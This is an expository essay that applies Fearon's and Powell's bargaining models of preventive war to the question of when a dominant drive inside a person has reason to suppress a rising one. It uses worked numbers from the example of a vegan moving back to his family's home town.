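# When a dominant drive has reason to suppress a rising one: power shifts and preventive conflict inside an agent

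## What power, agreement and suppression mean between drives

Preventive conflict is a fight that one party starts because it expects another to grow stronger. Political scientists study it mostly between states. A declining state may attack a rising one while it still has the better chance of winning. Something similar may happen inside a single agent. Several theories describe a person as a collection of drives, each pushing behaviour toward one kind of outcome, and each drive's influence changes with circumstances and practice. Suppose the dominant drive, the one with the most influence now, is about to lose influence to a rising one. The person might then take a step that has drawbacks but lastingly weakens the rising drive, while the dominant drive is still strong enough to cause that step. The theory of preventive war can help us work out when such a step would make sense.

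Suppose a vegan also cares about being a good son. In the supermarket, his veganism determines almost everything he buys, and he hardly thinks about his family. When his parents serve him a chicken they have cooked for Christmas Day, both concerns are active, but he can act on only one. The other can still affect what he does later. He may send money to an animal charity in January if he eats the chicken, or be unusually helpful for the rest of the visit if he refuses it.

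Now suppose he plans to move back to his home town for good. He will eat with his family several times a week, and he can foresee that the wish to keep the peace at table will count for much more than it does today. While he still lives alone, he could call off the move, pick a quarrel that ends the invitations, or vow in front of everyone he knows never to eat meat again. Any of these would protect his veganism, but he would lose things he values even as a vegan, such as company and goodwill. An obvious compromise is to eat his mother's cooking a few times a year and keep to plants otherwise. Does the dominant drive have a reason to suppress the rising one when that compromise is available?

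### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

A dominant drive may have no good reason to suppress a rising one, even if it expects to gain more than it loses. James Fearon (1995) showed this about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, contrary to what many writers on war had held. Fighting destroys things of value, and both sides know this beforehand. They could agree now on the division they expect the fight to produce on average, and share what it would have destroyed. So a state can expect to gain from war, compared with doing nothing, and still have no good reason to fight, because some bargain would leave it even better off. A forecast of decline does not change this by itself. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has strong reason to offer concessions, and a theory of preventive war has to explain why the declining state does not take them.

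Fearon gives the example of two people with $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, each keeps the agreed share. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first side wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the stake, then both prefer any share for the first side between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to fighting. The result assumes a single true probability of victory, parties who do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and a stake that can be finely divided.

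*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) instead represents the loss from fighting as a fraction d of the stake, which is destroyed whoever wins. This version is easier to apply to drives. Let p, the rising drive's influence, be the probability that it would win a contest for lasting control held now. A fight is then worth p(1 − d) to the rising drive and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the dominant one. These are their lock-in values, meaning what each can secure by fighting, whatever the other does. They add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division can give each drive its lock-in value and leave a remainder of d, which is the bargaining surplus.

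Suppose that suppression destroys a fifth of the benefits, so that d = 0.2, and compare a weak rising drive with a strong one:

| Influence of the rising drive (p) | Its lock-in value | Lock-in value of the dominant drive | Surplus | Shares for the rising drive that beat a fight for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | between 0.16 and 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | between 0.48 and 0.68 |

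The surplus is the same in both rows. A stronger rival gets better terms, but at any fixed level of strength, some agreement is better than fighting. Powell considers a party that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It concedes exactly the other side's lock-in value and keeps everything else, which leaves it better off by d than if it had fought, however large the concession. If the vegan's two drives had fixed strengths, suppression would never be better than agreement, even against a very powerful wish to please his family.

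The difficulty is that the two ranges in the last column do not overlap. Any share that both drives prefer to a fight while the rising drive is weak, such as a quarter, is less than that drive can win by force once it is strong.

### Why the inability to commit is what matters

Fearon considers three reasons rational parties might fail to reach a bargain that would suit them both. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. The stake may be indivisible. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

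Private information can eliminate the bargaining range. If each of the two people splitting the $100 feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Talking does not easily fix this, because a weak party gains by pretending to be strong. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. The Japanese had good intelligence behind this estimate, but they could not have shared it without spoiling their plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

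Misjudgement of this kind happens inside people too. A man who has just given up smoking may be wrong about how strong the craving will be in a week. But private information is a poor explanation for struggles that last decades. Powell cites Fearon's later finding that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's abilities and resolve well. Drives that have shared one life for thirty years should presumably know each other at least as well.

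Powell also points out that Britain moved toward war in 1939 as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted. If ignorance were the only cause of conflict, learning should always bring peace nearer. Self-knowledge could plausibly have a similar effect within a person. The vegan might act in advance if he can accurately predict how family meals will affect him, but he has no particular reason to if he has no idea. Powell therefore asks what conflict remains under complete information, when every party knows the others' aims and strength, what they would lose by fighting, and how all of these will change.

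Indivisible stakes, such as whether the vegan eats the chicken, lead to a fight only if the drives cannot commit to a settlement. Fearon accepted indivisibility as a logically sound explanation for fighting but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because parties can usually link one issue to another, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never explains a fight. Suppose the drives cannot divide control, and a contest would give it to the rising drive with probability 0.2. They could instead hold a lottery with the same odds, which would be worth 0.2 to the rising drive and 0.8 to the dominant one, compared with 0.16 and 0.64 for the contest. Both would gain, even if they like to gamble. But the loser of the draw may refuse to abide by it, which is a commitment problem.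 Powell compares this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if neither can go to court afterwards.

When power is shifting, a commitment problem arises because the rising party would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest, since the promise might spare it an attack, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to get more. Fearon stresses that this requires no bad faith or change of heart, since everyone's motives are known and constant. The declining side need not expect an attack either. It fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger. Whether that fear justifies a fight depends on the size of the shift compared with the bargaining surplus.

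In Powell's general setting, parties, which need not be states, divide a flow of benefits over time. They cannot commit to future divisions, but each can use power to lock in an expected share of the flow. Using power destroys some of the flow, and the amounts they can lock in change over time. Powell finds this structure in models of coups, democratic transitions, civil wars and preventive wars. It also appears in Rui de Figueiredo's work on policy insulation, in which politicians use bureaucratic means to protect a policy from their opponents, even though this reduces efficiency. This last case involves no armies and is perhaps the closest to a person who restricts his own later choices before his mood changes.

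No published model seems to apply Fearon's or Powell's results to drives within one agent. Any such calculation therefore adapts results about separate actors, and it can be no better than the match between the terms in those results and their counterparts among drives.

### Drives as parties to a bargain

The comparison between a divided person and quarrelling countries is much older than these models, but the psychiatrist George Ainslie made it precise. Ainslie (2001), in *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests*, a chapter of his book *Breakdown of Will*, uses the term "limited warfare" for the relation between parties that have some goals in common and some that conflict. Countries compete for trade advantages but want to avoid a trade war. A husband wants a holiday in the mountains and his wife wants the shore, but neither wants to spoil the holiday by fighting. A person wants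 today to stay sober tomorrow night, will want tomorrow night to get drunk, and at neither time wants to become an alcoholic. Ainslie calls the parties in this last case interests, and he holds that their relation is of the same kind as the others. In each example, the shared goal is what both sides stand to lose by fighting, so it plays the same role as the cost of fighting in Powell's model.

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, derives these interests from the way people discount delayed rewards. Under exponential discounting, a reward would lose a constant proportion of its value for each day of delay, so two future rewards would keep the same ranking as both came closer. A hyperbolic curve, in which value is inversely proportional to delay, fits experiments on animals and people better. Suppose a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + D). A reward of 50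 in ten days is worth about 4.5 now, and a reward of 100 three days after that is worth about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. Ten days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 50, while the larger is worth 25, so the person abandons the plan and takes the smaller one.

So an interest in the smaller, sooner reward becomes dominant for a time, and the person can often foresee this. Ainslie concludes that an option that is dominant now must include some way to forestall incompatible options that are likely to become dominant later. This covers most of the logic of prevention, but it leaves out the other half of Fearon's puzzle, which is why the two interests don't reach a bargain that spares them both the losses of fighting.

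Shard theory starts from learning instead of delay. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short account by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and activated by context. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward centre responds, and the brain gives more weight to the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. Shards grow stronger with repeated reinforcement and may wither without it. A coalition of shards could therefore gain control by keeping its rivals from being activated or from forming. This would be a pure form of preventive suppression if shards can look ahead, which is open to dispute.

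Ainslie's account suggests that a drive's influence shifts temporarily with the distance of its reward, as it does for a drinker between morning and evening. Shard theory suggests that influence can also change permanently, because a new setting activates and reinforces a drive more often. The vegan's return to his home town is an example of this lasting change, and it is closer to the shift in Fearon's model, where the rising side becomes stronger once and stays stronger.

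Fearon's and Powell's models give the parties a constant discount factor δ, the weight of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. This is exponential discounting, but Ainslie's interests exist only because people as a whole do not discount exponentially. The two can be reconciled by assuming, as Ainslie does not, that each drive discounts its own future at a constant rate and that the person's preferences swing because the dominant drive changes.

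### Carrying the terms over

The words "accept" and "offer" are shorthand here. A drive "accepts" a compromise if the person keeps living by it and the drive does not lead him to overturn it. A drive "offers" a compromise if it leads him to adopt a plan that leaves room for the other drive. The mathematics does not require a drive to have thoughts of its own, but it does require behaviour to respond to what will happen later.

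The models need a quantity that the drives can divide in every period, with shares that total one. Time is the most convenient choice, since hours divide finely, and it fits drives such as ambition and family life that compete for evenings. Attention is probably closer to what drives compete for from moment to moment, but it is harder to measure. For the vegan, actions such as meals are a better unit, and a share of 0.16 for the family drive then means roughly one meal in six. The choice of unit affects the answer because a drive may care much more about some units than others. One Christmas dinner may matter more to his parents than fifty weekday lunches, and a count of meals would then misstate what each drive gets. It is safer to count benefits, as each drive would rank them, and to use hours or meals as a rough guide. Some choices also serve both drives at once. If his mother learns to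 cook a good lentil stew, the total benefit grows and the drives have less to fight over.

A drive's influence, p, differs from both how strongly the drive is felt at a given moment and the share of behaviour it now governs. On Christmas Day the wish to please his parents may be almost certain to decide what he eats but have only a small chance of ending his veganism, and only the second chance bears on p. The present share can also be higher or lower than p. Suppose the family drive now gets one meal in twenty, a share of 0.05, while its lock-in value is 0.16. Powell would call it dissatisfied, meaning that it prefers a fight to the status quo. The dominant drive does better to raise the family drive's share to 0.16 than to fight.

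The best evidence for estimating p is probably the person's own record: whether past resolutions survived a change of surroundings, and which concern gave way for good when two clashed over something important. This evidence won't give a precise estimate. The values 0.2 and 0.6 are there so that readers can check the reasoning.

Using a single p also assumes that it doesn't matter who moves first. Fearon shows that when it does matter, there may be no bargain that is safe from a surprise attack. In the $100 example with even odds, if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning to 0.75, each side can expect 75 − 20 = $55 from a surprise attack, after subtracting the $20 cost of fighting. No split of $100 gives both sides that much, so at least one always gains by attacking first, even when both would prefer the split to a fight. Fearon doubted that advantages of this size have often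 caused wars by themselves. They may be more common between drives, since the drive in control can act while the other is dormant. For example, a vegan who writes an angry letter to his parents in June does so when his wish to please them is weakest.

Suppression has to mean more than winning a decision. An earlier chapter of Ainslie's book, *The Elementary Interaction of Interests* (2001), gives the reason: an interest cannot eliminate a competitor just by offering more reward, since the competitor may undo the choice when its own turn at dominance comes. If the vegan refuses the chicken this year, he has settled this year's dinner. In Powell's model, by contrast, the winner of a fight takes the entire flow of later benefits and the loser gets nothing from then on. A step counts as suppression to the extent that its effects last without further effort, and people have several ways to take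 such a step:

- They can remove a habit, by replacing what they do in response to some cue until the cue no longer calls up the old behaviour.
- They can stay away from the contexts that activate the rival drive. For the vegan this means calling off the move.
- They can bind their later choices from outside. Ainslie mentions drugs that spoil the appetite, handing one's funds to a money manager, and joining groups that will exert pressure.
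- They can change what they care about. The vegan might persuade himself that people who eat meat do not deserve his consideration, family included. The Stoic and Buddhist ideals of escape from desire, which Ainslie cites as old attempts to replace the lower part of the mind altogether, aim at this on the largest scale.

Looking away from a temptation usually falls short of all these. Ainslie compares diverting attention to holding one's breath. It can get a person through a moment of panic, but someone with an addiction has to reconsider over hours or days, which is too long to keep looking away. Even the stronger methods are seldom complete, because a habit can return and a quarrel can heal. Powell's all-or-nothing contest leaves this out, so it makes suppression look more attractive to the winner than it often is.

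A compromise could also eliminate a drive without any fight, if it gave that drive nothing for years. According to *The Elementary Interaction of Interests*, an interest that is never the highest bidder will eventually die out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Breakdown of Will* likewise describes interests as competing for selection and hence for survival. States do not generally disappear because they went without concessions for a while, but drives might, and this risk limits how much a rising drive can safely concede to gain time.

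The cost of suppression, d, covers whatever suppression destroys that the surviving drive would have enjoyed. It excludes the defeated drive's lost satisfactions, because the probabilities of winning and losing already account for those. For example, a vegan who breaks with his parents loses money and help that he could have used for vegan purposes too. Ainslie identifies a less obvious cost. He considers it most effective to control oneself by treating each choice as a test case for a whole series of similar choices, but he warns that this method leads to compulsive side effects. A rule rigid enough to defeat a rival drive may then also apply where it serves no drive.

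Anyone applying the model must also decide whether the cost of fighting is a single loss or a continuing one. Fearon subtracts a single loss at the time of the fight, while Powell removes a fraction of every later benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady flow of one unit per period is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units in total. Losing one whole period's benefits takes away 1 of those units, while losing a fifth of the benefits in every period takes away 4. The gap widens as the parties become more patient, because the continuing loss grows with the value they place on the future while the single loss stays fixed. Fearon's version fits a few miserable weeks after a quarrel, and Powell's fits estrangement or a vow that makes every restaurant meal difficult for life. Powell's is the more natural default because suppression is by definition meant to last.

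Fearon illustrates the need for an enforcer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face him in a gunfight. Neither can trust the other's promise of peace unless a capable sheriff can enforce it. States have no such enforcer, and applying his argument to drives assumes that they have none either. Many theories of the mind reject this assumption. Ainslie, for example, attributes to rational choice theory a picture of the ego as a superior that coordinates obedient subordinates. Such a superior could guarantee any bargain among them, which would remove the commitment problem.

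Ainslie responds by asking what would guide such a faculty. Roy Baumeister and others have compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use and strengthens with training. Ainslie objects that a muscle can serve any purpose, so we still need to explain why it does not serve the tempting option. He thinks the will is itself a bargaining situation, like the "will" of the nations that refrained from using poison gas in the Second World War. His objection does not rule out an inner referee, but anyone who relies on one has to explain what keeps it independent of the parties.

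Other people are a more dependable source of enforcement. A spouse or a written contract can hold someone to an arrangement long after his priorities have changed. The same devices can also enforce suppression, and only the terms distinguish it from a compromise. If the vegan gets his sister to promise never to let him eat meat, he has tried to shut out the rising drive. If she promises to hold him to plants except on family holidays, she is guaranteeing a compromise that protects the weaker drive as well as the stronger. When no such person is available, repetition can provide some of the enforcement, as Ainslie suggests in *“Eyes Open” Self-Control*, where he treats successive choices as rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can't help Fearon's gunslingers, because a man who has been shot in the back can't retaliate in a later round.

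## Testing a single expected shift

Suppose nobody can hold the vegan to a compromise, and his move home will raise the influence of his family drive (the rising drive, R) from 0.2 to 0.6. The rise happens in one step between one period and the next, and it is permanent. For now, his veganism (the dominant drive, D) would still win a contest for lasting control four times out of five. Whether D has reason to start that contest depends on what it can expect from suppressing R immediately and the most it could expect from leaving R alone.

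### The two sides of the comparison

Each outcome is a discounted average per period, where one unit is everything the two drives could enjoy in one period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted total is 20 times this average.

Suppressing R now is worth D's lock-in value, (1 − p)(1 − d), which is 0.64 in the example.

The value of peace takes longer to work out, because it depends on what R can credibly offer:

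1. While R is still weak, it can concede everything. D then gets 1 in the present period and could not possibly get more.
2. From the next period on, R would win a contest with probability p + Δ, so it can secure (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period by fighting. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
3. Once R is strong it has no reason to live on less than that, whatever it promised earlier. D can therefore count on at most 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 per period after the shift.
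4. The present period carries 1 − δ = 0.05 of the total weight, and all later periods together carry 0.95. The best peace D can hope for is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.544.

In symbols, that last figure is 1 − δ(p + Δ)(1 − d). So D has reason to suppress R if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + Δ)(1 − d).

In the example, 0.64 exceeds 0.544, so the vegan drive does better by acting now, even if the family drive would give up every meal until the move and afterwards take no more than it could win by force.

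Solving the inequality for R's later influence gives p + Δ > [p + d/(1 − d)]/δ. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, so any shift larger than about 0.27 is enough. As D becomes very patient, δ approaches 1 and the condition reduces to Δ > d/(1 − d), or Δ > 0.25 here. Powell writes the same limit as Δ(1 − d) > d, which is perhaps easier to remember because it says that D's gain from fighting now instead of later must exceed what fighting destroys.

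The threshold rises quickly with the share of later benefits that suppression destroys. If suppression destroyed 10 per cent of them, a shift of 0.13 would be enough to justify it, but at 30 per cent the shift would have to be 0.46. Above about 43 per cent, no shift could justify suppression on this test, because R's influence cannot rise above 1.

The outcome in the example is wasteful, since a fifth of all later value disappears. A permanent split of 0.74 to 0.26 would give each drive 0.1 more than it can expect from a fight. D only needs the equivalent of 0.64, but R cannot credibly promise even that. If R conceded everything before the move, it would still have to accept about 0.38 per period permanently afterwards, when it could get 0.48 by fighting. Any resolution the vegan makes while he lives alone likewise has to hold in a home where the family drive could gain by overturning it.

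### Powell's general condition

The comparison does not depend on the details of the contest. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) proves a version of it that also covers coups, civil wars and policy insulation.

Let B be the discounted total of all benefits from now on, and let M_D and M_R be the two lock-in values, also as totals. To keep D from fighting, R has to offer at least M_D(now). The most it can credibly offer is today's whole benefit plus the part of the future that exceeds its own later lock-in value, which makes 1 + δ[B − M_R(next)]. For a steady flow, B equals 1 + δB, so this offer is the same as B − δM_R(next). Bargaining fails if M_D(now) is larger. Subtracting M_R(now) from both sides and rearranging gives

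δM_R(next) − M_R(now) > B − [M_D(now) + M_R(now)].

The left-hand side is the growth in R's lock-in value, with the later value discounted. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, R's lock-in value rises from 3.2 to 9.6 units, so the left-hand side is 0.95 × 9.6 − 3.2 = 5.92. The surplus is 20 − (12.8 + 3.2) = 4, so the condition holds.

Powell points out two other ways to read the same inequality. One is to add D's claim now to R's discounted claim in the next period. The total is 12.8 + 9.12 = 21.92 units, but only 20 are available. The other is to compare the 12.8 units D needs with the most that R can credibly transfer, 10.88. Both give a shortfall of 1.92 units. Adding the claims is probably the easiest way to apply the test informally, since it needs no separate estimate of the surplus.

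If nothing will change, M_R(next) equals M_R(now) and the left-hand side is slightly negative (−0.16 units in the example). The surplus is never negative, so the condition cannot hold. This matches the earlier result that drives of fixed strength always have some agreement that is better than a fight.

The general form is also useful when D can lock something in without an even-handed contest. If calling off the move would almost certainly protect the man's veganism but lose a fifth of its later benefits, D's lock-in value is close to 0.8 per period, not 0.64, and the higher figure should go on the left-hand side of the comparison.

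Powell doubts that influence between states often shifts by more than the surplus within a single period. Differences in economic growth seem to change military power too slowly, though he adds that realistic numbers are very hard to choose for such simple models. Another reason for doubt, which he gives in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, is that a party facing a bad shock can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. He finds large jumps easier to believe in legislatures, where a party that loses a few seats can lose its majority and all the privileges attached to it.

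People's lives do sometimes change this abruptly. When someone moves in with a partner, has a child or starts a job with fixed hours, what used to take effort becomes the default. The vegan's shift could be large because his mother will be cooking for everyone, so he will have to refuse meat every evening instead of just not buying it. But he can also find vegan friends in the town and practise declining politely. An estimate of Δ should allow for such efforts, so it will often be smaller than one based only on the change in surroundings.

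### The peace that the dominant drive fears

R never attacks in this calculation. If D leaves R alone and the two settle peacefully after the move, the man eats with his family more often and more on their terms. D's share is then at most 0.52, which is less than it would have gotten on average by trying to suppress R earlier. This is what Fearon means when he says that a declining state fears the later peace.

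Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed at the growth of Russian military power. Russia might never have attacked, since war would still have harmed it. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austria would have had to accept, and German and Austrian leaders thought this could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

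He does not claim that this reasoning alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way over Serbia, and the prospect of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war. Preventive reasons within a person may also work mostly alongside other motives. A man who is already annoyed with his parents may need only a weak preventive reason to pick the quarrel.

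Fearon points out that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting larger demands, its bargaining position would not get worse and it would have no need to fight now. The vegan might try this by resolving to break with his family if they ever press him to eat meat. After the move, however, a fight would be worth only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the vegan drive, so any compromise worth even slightly more would be better for it than carrying out the threat.

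### How the cost and the later bargain change the answer

Fearon's own preventive-war model has a much lower threshold. Fighting costs the declining side an amount c, paid once, and the rising side makes all the demands. After the shift it therefore leaves the declining side only what that side could still get by fighting. If R's influence goes from p₁ to p₂, D has reason to fight when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

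The right-hand side is very small because D loses nearly as much by keeping the peace as by fighting. If D suppresses R, it loses c now. If D waits, R will later raise its demands until D is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Because D wants to avoid losing c in a fight, R can extract an extra amount worth c from the next period on, or δc today. Only the difference, c(1 − δ), counts against acting now. Averaging this single amount over all periods multiplies it by another 1 − δ. If c equals one whole period's benefits, the right-hand side is 0.0025, and a shift from 0.2 to a little over 0.213 is enough.

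It would be a mistake to put this low threshold down entirely to the fact that the cost is paid once. Fearon's model also differs from the calculation above in who benefits when the parties avoid a later fight. The calculation above let D keep that whole surplus after the shift, while Fearon gives it to R. With p at 0.2 and D getting everything in the present period, the smallest shift that justifies suppression is:

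| Cost of suppression | Who keeps the later surplus | Threshold shift, δ = 0.95 | Threshold shift, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of every later benefit | D | 0.274 | 0.255 |
| A fifth of every later benefit | R | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| One period's total benefit, lost once by each drive | D | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| One period's total benefit, lost once by each drive | R | 0.013 | 0.002 |

The threshold stays well above zero as D becomes more patient only in the top row. A one-off cost becomes negligible relative to an endless future, which Powell gives as a reason for not limiting the cost to a single period. But even a permanent cost does little to prevent fighting if R will take everything that the drives save by not fighting. D can then expect only its own fighting value, which falls as soon as R grows stronger. Powell finds the same dependence on bargaining power in a related model of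 Fearon's, in which concessions themselves alter the balance of power. It takes a jump of d/(1 − d) to make very patient parties fight when the side making concessions has the bargaining power, but any jump is enough when the gaining side has it.

If a case passes the test with D keeping the surplus, no credible offer could have prevented suppression, while if it fails, peace is possible but not guaranteed. In the shared example, R can always make an offer that prevents suppression when the shift is below 0.024, and can never do so when it is above 0.274. Between those values, the result depends on how the drives would divide the later surplus, and the threshold is about 0.15 if they divide it evenly. The expected shift of 0.4 exceeds the threshold under any division.

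For drives, the realistic threshold is probably below 0.27. A drive that has become more influential will often shape the person's plans, and those plans seem unlikely to leave the weaker drive all of the surplus. This is a guess, though, and long-standing habits of compromise might preserve a fairly generous share for the weakened drive.

If the losses from suppression were mostly one-time, like the deposit the vegan forfeits when he calls off the move, a patient drive would have reason to suppress a rival at the first sign of growth. But people don't generally break with their families over every small change they foresee in their own priorities. Perhaps lasting suppression nearly always brings lasting losses, or perhaps drives are much less patient than these models assume.

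### When keeping a rival in check costs too much

A drive may also have reason to suppress a rival whose influence is not growing. The models so far assume that fighting uses up resources and peace does not. Powell describes a separate mechanism, based on the fact that states pay for armies in peacetime too. A state that can deter its rival may still prefer to attack, because removing the threat once is cheaper than deterring it forever.

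President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a letter to his Secretary of State in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether they ought to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

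In Powell's model, each state divides its resources between consumption and arms. If two very patient states spend fractions m₁ and m₂ of the total on arms in every period, at least one of them prefers to attack when the fraction destroyed by fighting, d, is less than m₁ + m₂ plus a term for the advantage of arming for an attack. Even if that advantage is negligible, at least one state prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller fraction of the total than the two spend on arms, because the winner can stop arming and consume everything that survives. In an example from Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War*, the odds of victory are the same whether both sides arm or neither does, but arming leaves both poorer. Slantchev suggests that quarrels over sacred places may turn violent partly because each side has to keep up a permanent guard against the other.

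The equivalent for a drive is the continuing effort to hold back a rival. A man who has cut down on drinking may avoid certain friends, take a longer route home and count his glasses at parties. Suppose the drive to drink has a constant influence of 0.2 and suppressing it would destroy a fifth of later benefits. The lock-in values then add up to 0.8. If this vigilance uses up 0.15 of what the drives could enjoy in each period, 0.85 is left, and some division still leaves both drives better off than fighting. If it uses up 0.25, only 0.75 is left, and at least one drive would do better to fight.

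This argument assumes that suppression ends the need for vigilance, which may not be true. A comment on *Towards sub agent dynamics and conflict*, an online essay about competing preferences, suggests that people keep drinking for years partly because social cues and advertising reinforce the wish to drink. A man who swears off alcohol but keeps the same friends may have to be as watchful as before. The effort then counts against both options, so it gives him no reason to choose suppression. He would gain more by removing the cues, for example by leaving a job where every deal is made in a bar.

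### Common errors in applying the test

Most mistakes come from putting the wrong quantity on one side of the comparison.

- **Leaving out the compromises.** The vegan may weigh a quarrel with his parents against eating roast chicken every night. The proper alternative to suppression is the best arrangement that the family drive would still have reason to keep after the move.
- **Treating the loss of first place as decisive.** What matters is the size of the shift, and the halfway mark has no special significance. If R goes from 0.05 to 0.45, D remains the stronger drive, but it has reason to act, since 0.76 exceeds 0.658. If R goes from 0.45 to 0.65, it overtakes D, but suppression is worth 0.44 to D and peace could be worth up to 0.506.
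- **Confusing influence with the share of behaviour.** After the move the family drive may decide five dinners a week instead of one a month. If its chance of ending his veganism for good has only risen from 0.2 to 0.25, peace can be worth up to 0.81 to the vegan drive, far more than the 0.64 from suppression.
- **Forgetting that R would also pay for a fight.** Once strong, R can secure 0.48 per period, not 0.6. Using 0.6 lowers the threshold shift from 0.27 to 0.18 and makes suppression look better than it is.
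- **Compressing a gradual change into one step.** A rise of 0.4 over ten years is not a shift of 0.4 if the periods are single years, and it needs a different calculation.
- **Taking D's reason for the person's reason.** The vegan drive gains by suppression in the shared example, but a fifth of everything the man could have enjoyed is lost. He has a good reason to look for someone who can enforce a compromise before he lets either drive settle the matter.

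## Testing a slow shift

A person's priorities usually change gradually. Suppose the vegan stays in his own flat but spends more weeks with his ageing parents every year. The influence of the family drive (R) still rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but over five years, at 0.08 a year. When the whole change came in one step, the vegan drive (D) had to expect a rise of about 0.27 before it had reason to suppress R, assuming R offered the most generous terms it credibly could. Each yearly step is far smaller than that. If D judges each step by itself, it never has reason to suppress R, yet after five years it is as weak as the sudden move would have left it.

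### The case for small steps

Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models a gradual shift in power between two states that bargain over territory. In each period the declining state either proposes a division or attacks. The rising state's chance of winning a war grows by the same amount in each of a fixed number of periods and then stops, and both states know this from the start. If they are patient enough, bargaining is sure to break down when the growth in a single period exceeds their combined losses from fighting, averaged over time. Powell concluded that smaller steps do not cause war, because the declining state does better to concede just enough in each period to keep its rival from attacking.

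In this model, he doubts that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause wars. Suppose a rising state's chance of victory rose by 7 percentage points a year. By the one-step test, even a very patient rival would have reason to fight only if war destroyed less than about 6.5 percent of all later benefits, and great-power wars have probably destroyed more than that.

If the same conclusion held for drives, preventive suppression would make sense only around a few abrupt events, such as a birth or a move, because attachments and habits mostly grow by small steps.

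### Adding the steps together

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that this conclusion is too strong, because a slow shift can cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough. The one-step test considers only what R could win by force in the next period. But R will be stronger still in the period after that, and any peace that lasts has to satisfy R at its later strength too. Krainin therefore compares D's lock-in value now with R's highest discounted lock-in value at any later date. The derivation is short:

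1. Suppose the drives keep the peace for n periods. R can then fight, which secures it M_R(n), its lock-in value at that date.
2. Seen from today, this is worth δⁿM_R(n). R's share in the meantime cannot fall below zero, so the whole peace is worth at least this much to R.
3. D can have at most the rest of the total benefits, B − δⁿM_R(n).
4. By fighting today, D can secure M_D(now). If this is more than B − δⁿM_R(n) for any n, the peace cannot last for n periods.

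So peace must break down at some point if M_D(now) plus the highest value of δⁿM_R(n) comes to more than B. Setting n = 1 gives back the one-step test. With the contest used so far, the condition becomes

δⁿpₙ > p + d/(1 − d),

where pₙ is R's influence after n periods. The right-hand side is 0.45 in the shared example.

D can lock in 12.8 of the 20 units now, and R will be able to lock in 9.6 when its influence reaches 0.6. If the rise takes five periods, R's claim is worth 0.95⁵ × 9.6 = 7.43 units today. The two claims then total 20.23, slightly more than the 20 available, so D still has reason to suppress R. If the rise takes six periods, R's claim is worth 7.06 and the total is 19.86, so R can offer D enough to prevent suppression.

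These results are close to the threshold. If suppression destroyed 21 percent of later benefits instead of 20, D would have no reason to act even against the five-period rise. Nobody could estimate the damage from a family quarrel that precisely, so the safer conclusion for a discount factor of 0.95 is that whether D has reason to suppress changes at around five periods.

The more patient D is, the slower the rise it has reason to suppress. With a discount factor of 0.99, D has reason to suppress R if the rise takes 28 periods or fewer. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is 287 periods. As D becomes very patient, δⁿ approaches 1 for any fixed n, and the condition reduces to pₙ − p > d/(1 − d), which depends on the total shift but not on its speed. A very patient drive would have as much reason to act against a rise of 0.4 over fifty periods as against the same rise over one.

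An impatient drive may be in the opposite position. If the rise took forty periods and the discount factor were 0.95, R's discounted lock-in value would never be higher than it is today. The eventual peace would be worse for D, but too far off to matter much.

### Why slowness helps at all

A slow shift helps R because R stays weak for longer and has more time to make concessions, not because each step is small. Powell calls this period of weakness the "concession phase". At a discount factor of 0.95, the phase carried 5 percent of the total weight in the sudden move, where it lasted one period. It carries about 23 percent if it lasts five periods and about 26 percent if it lasts six.

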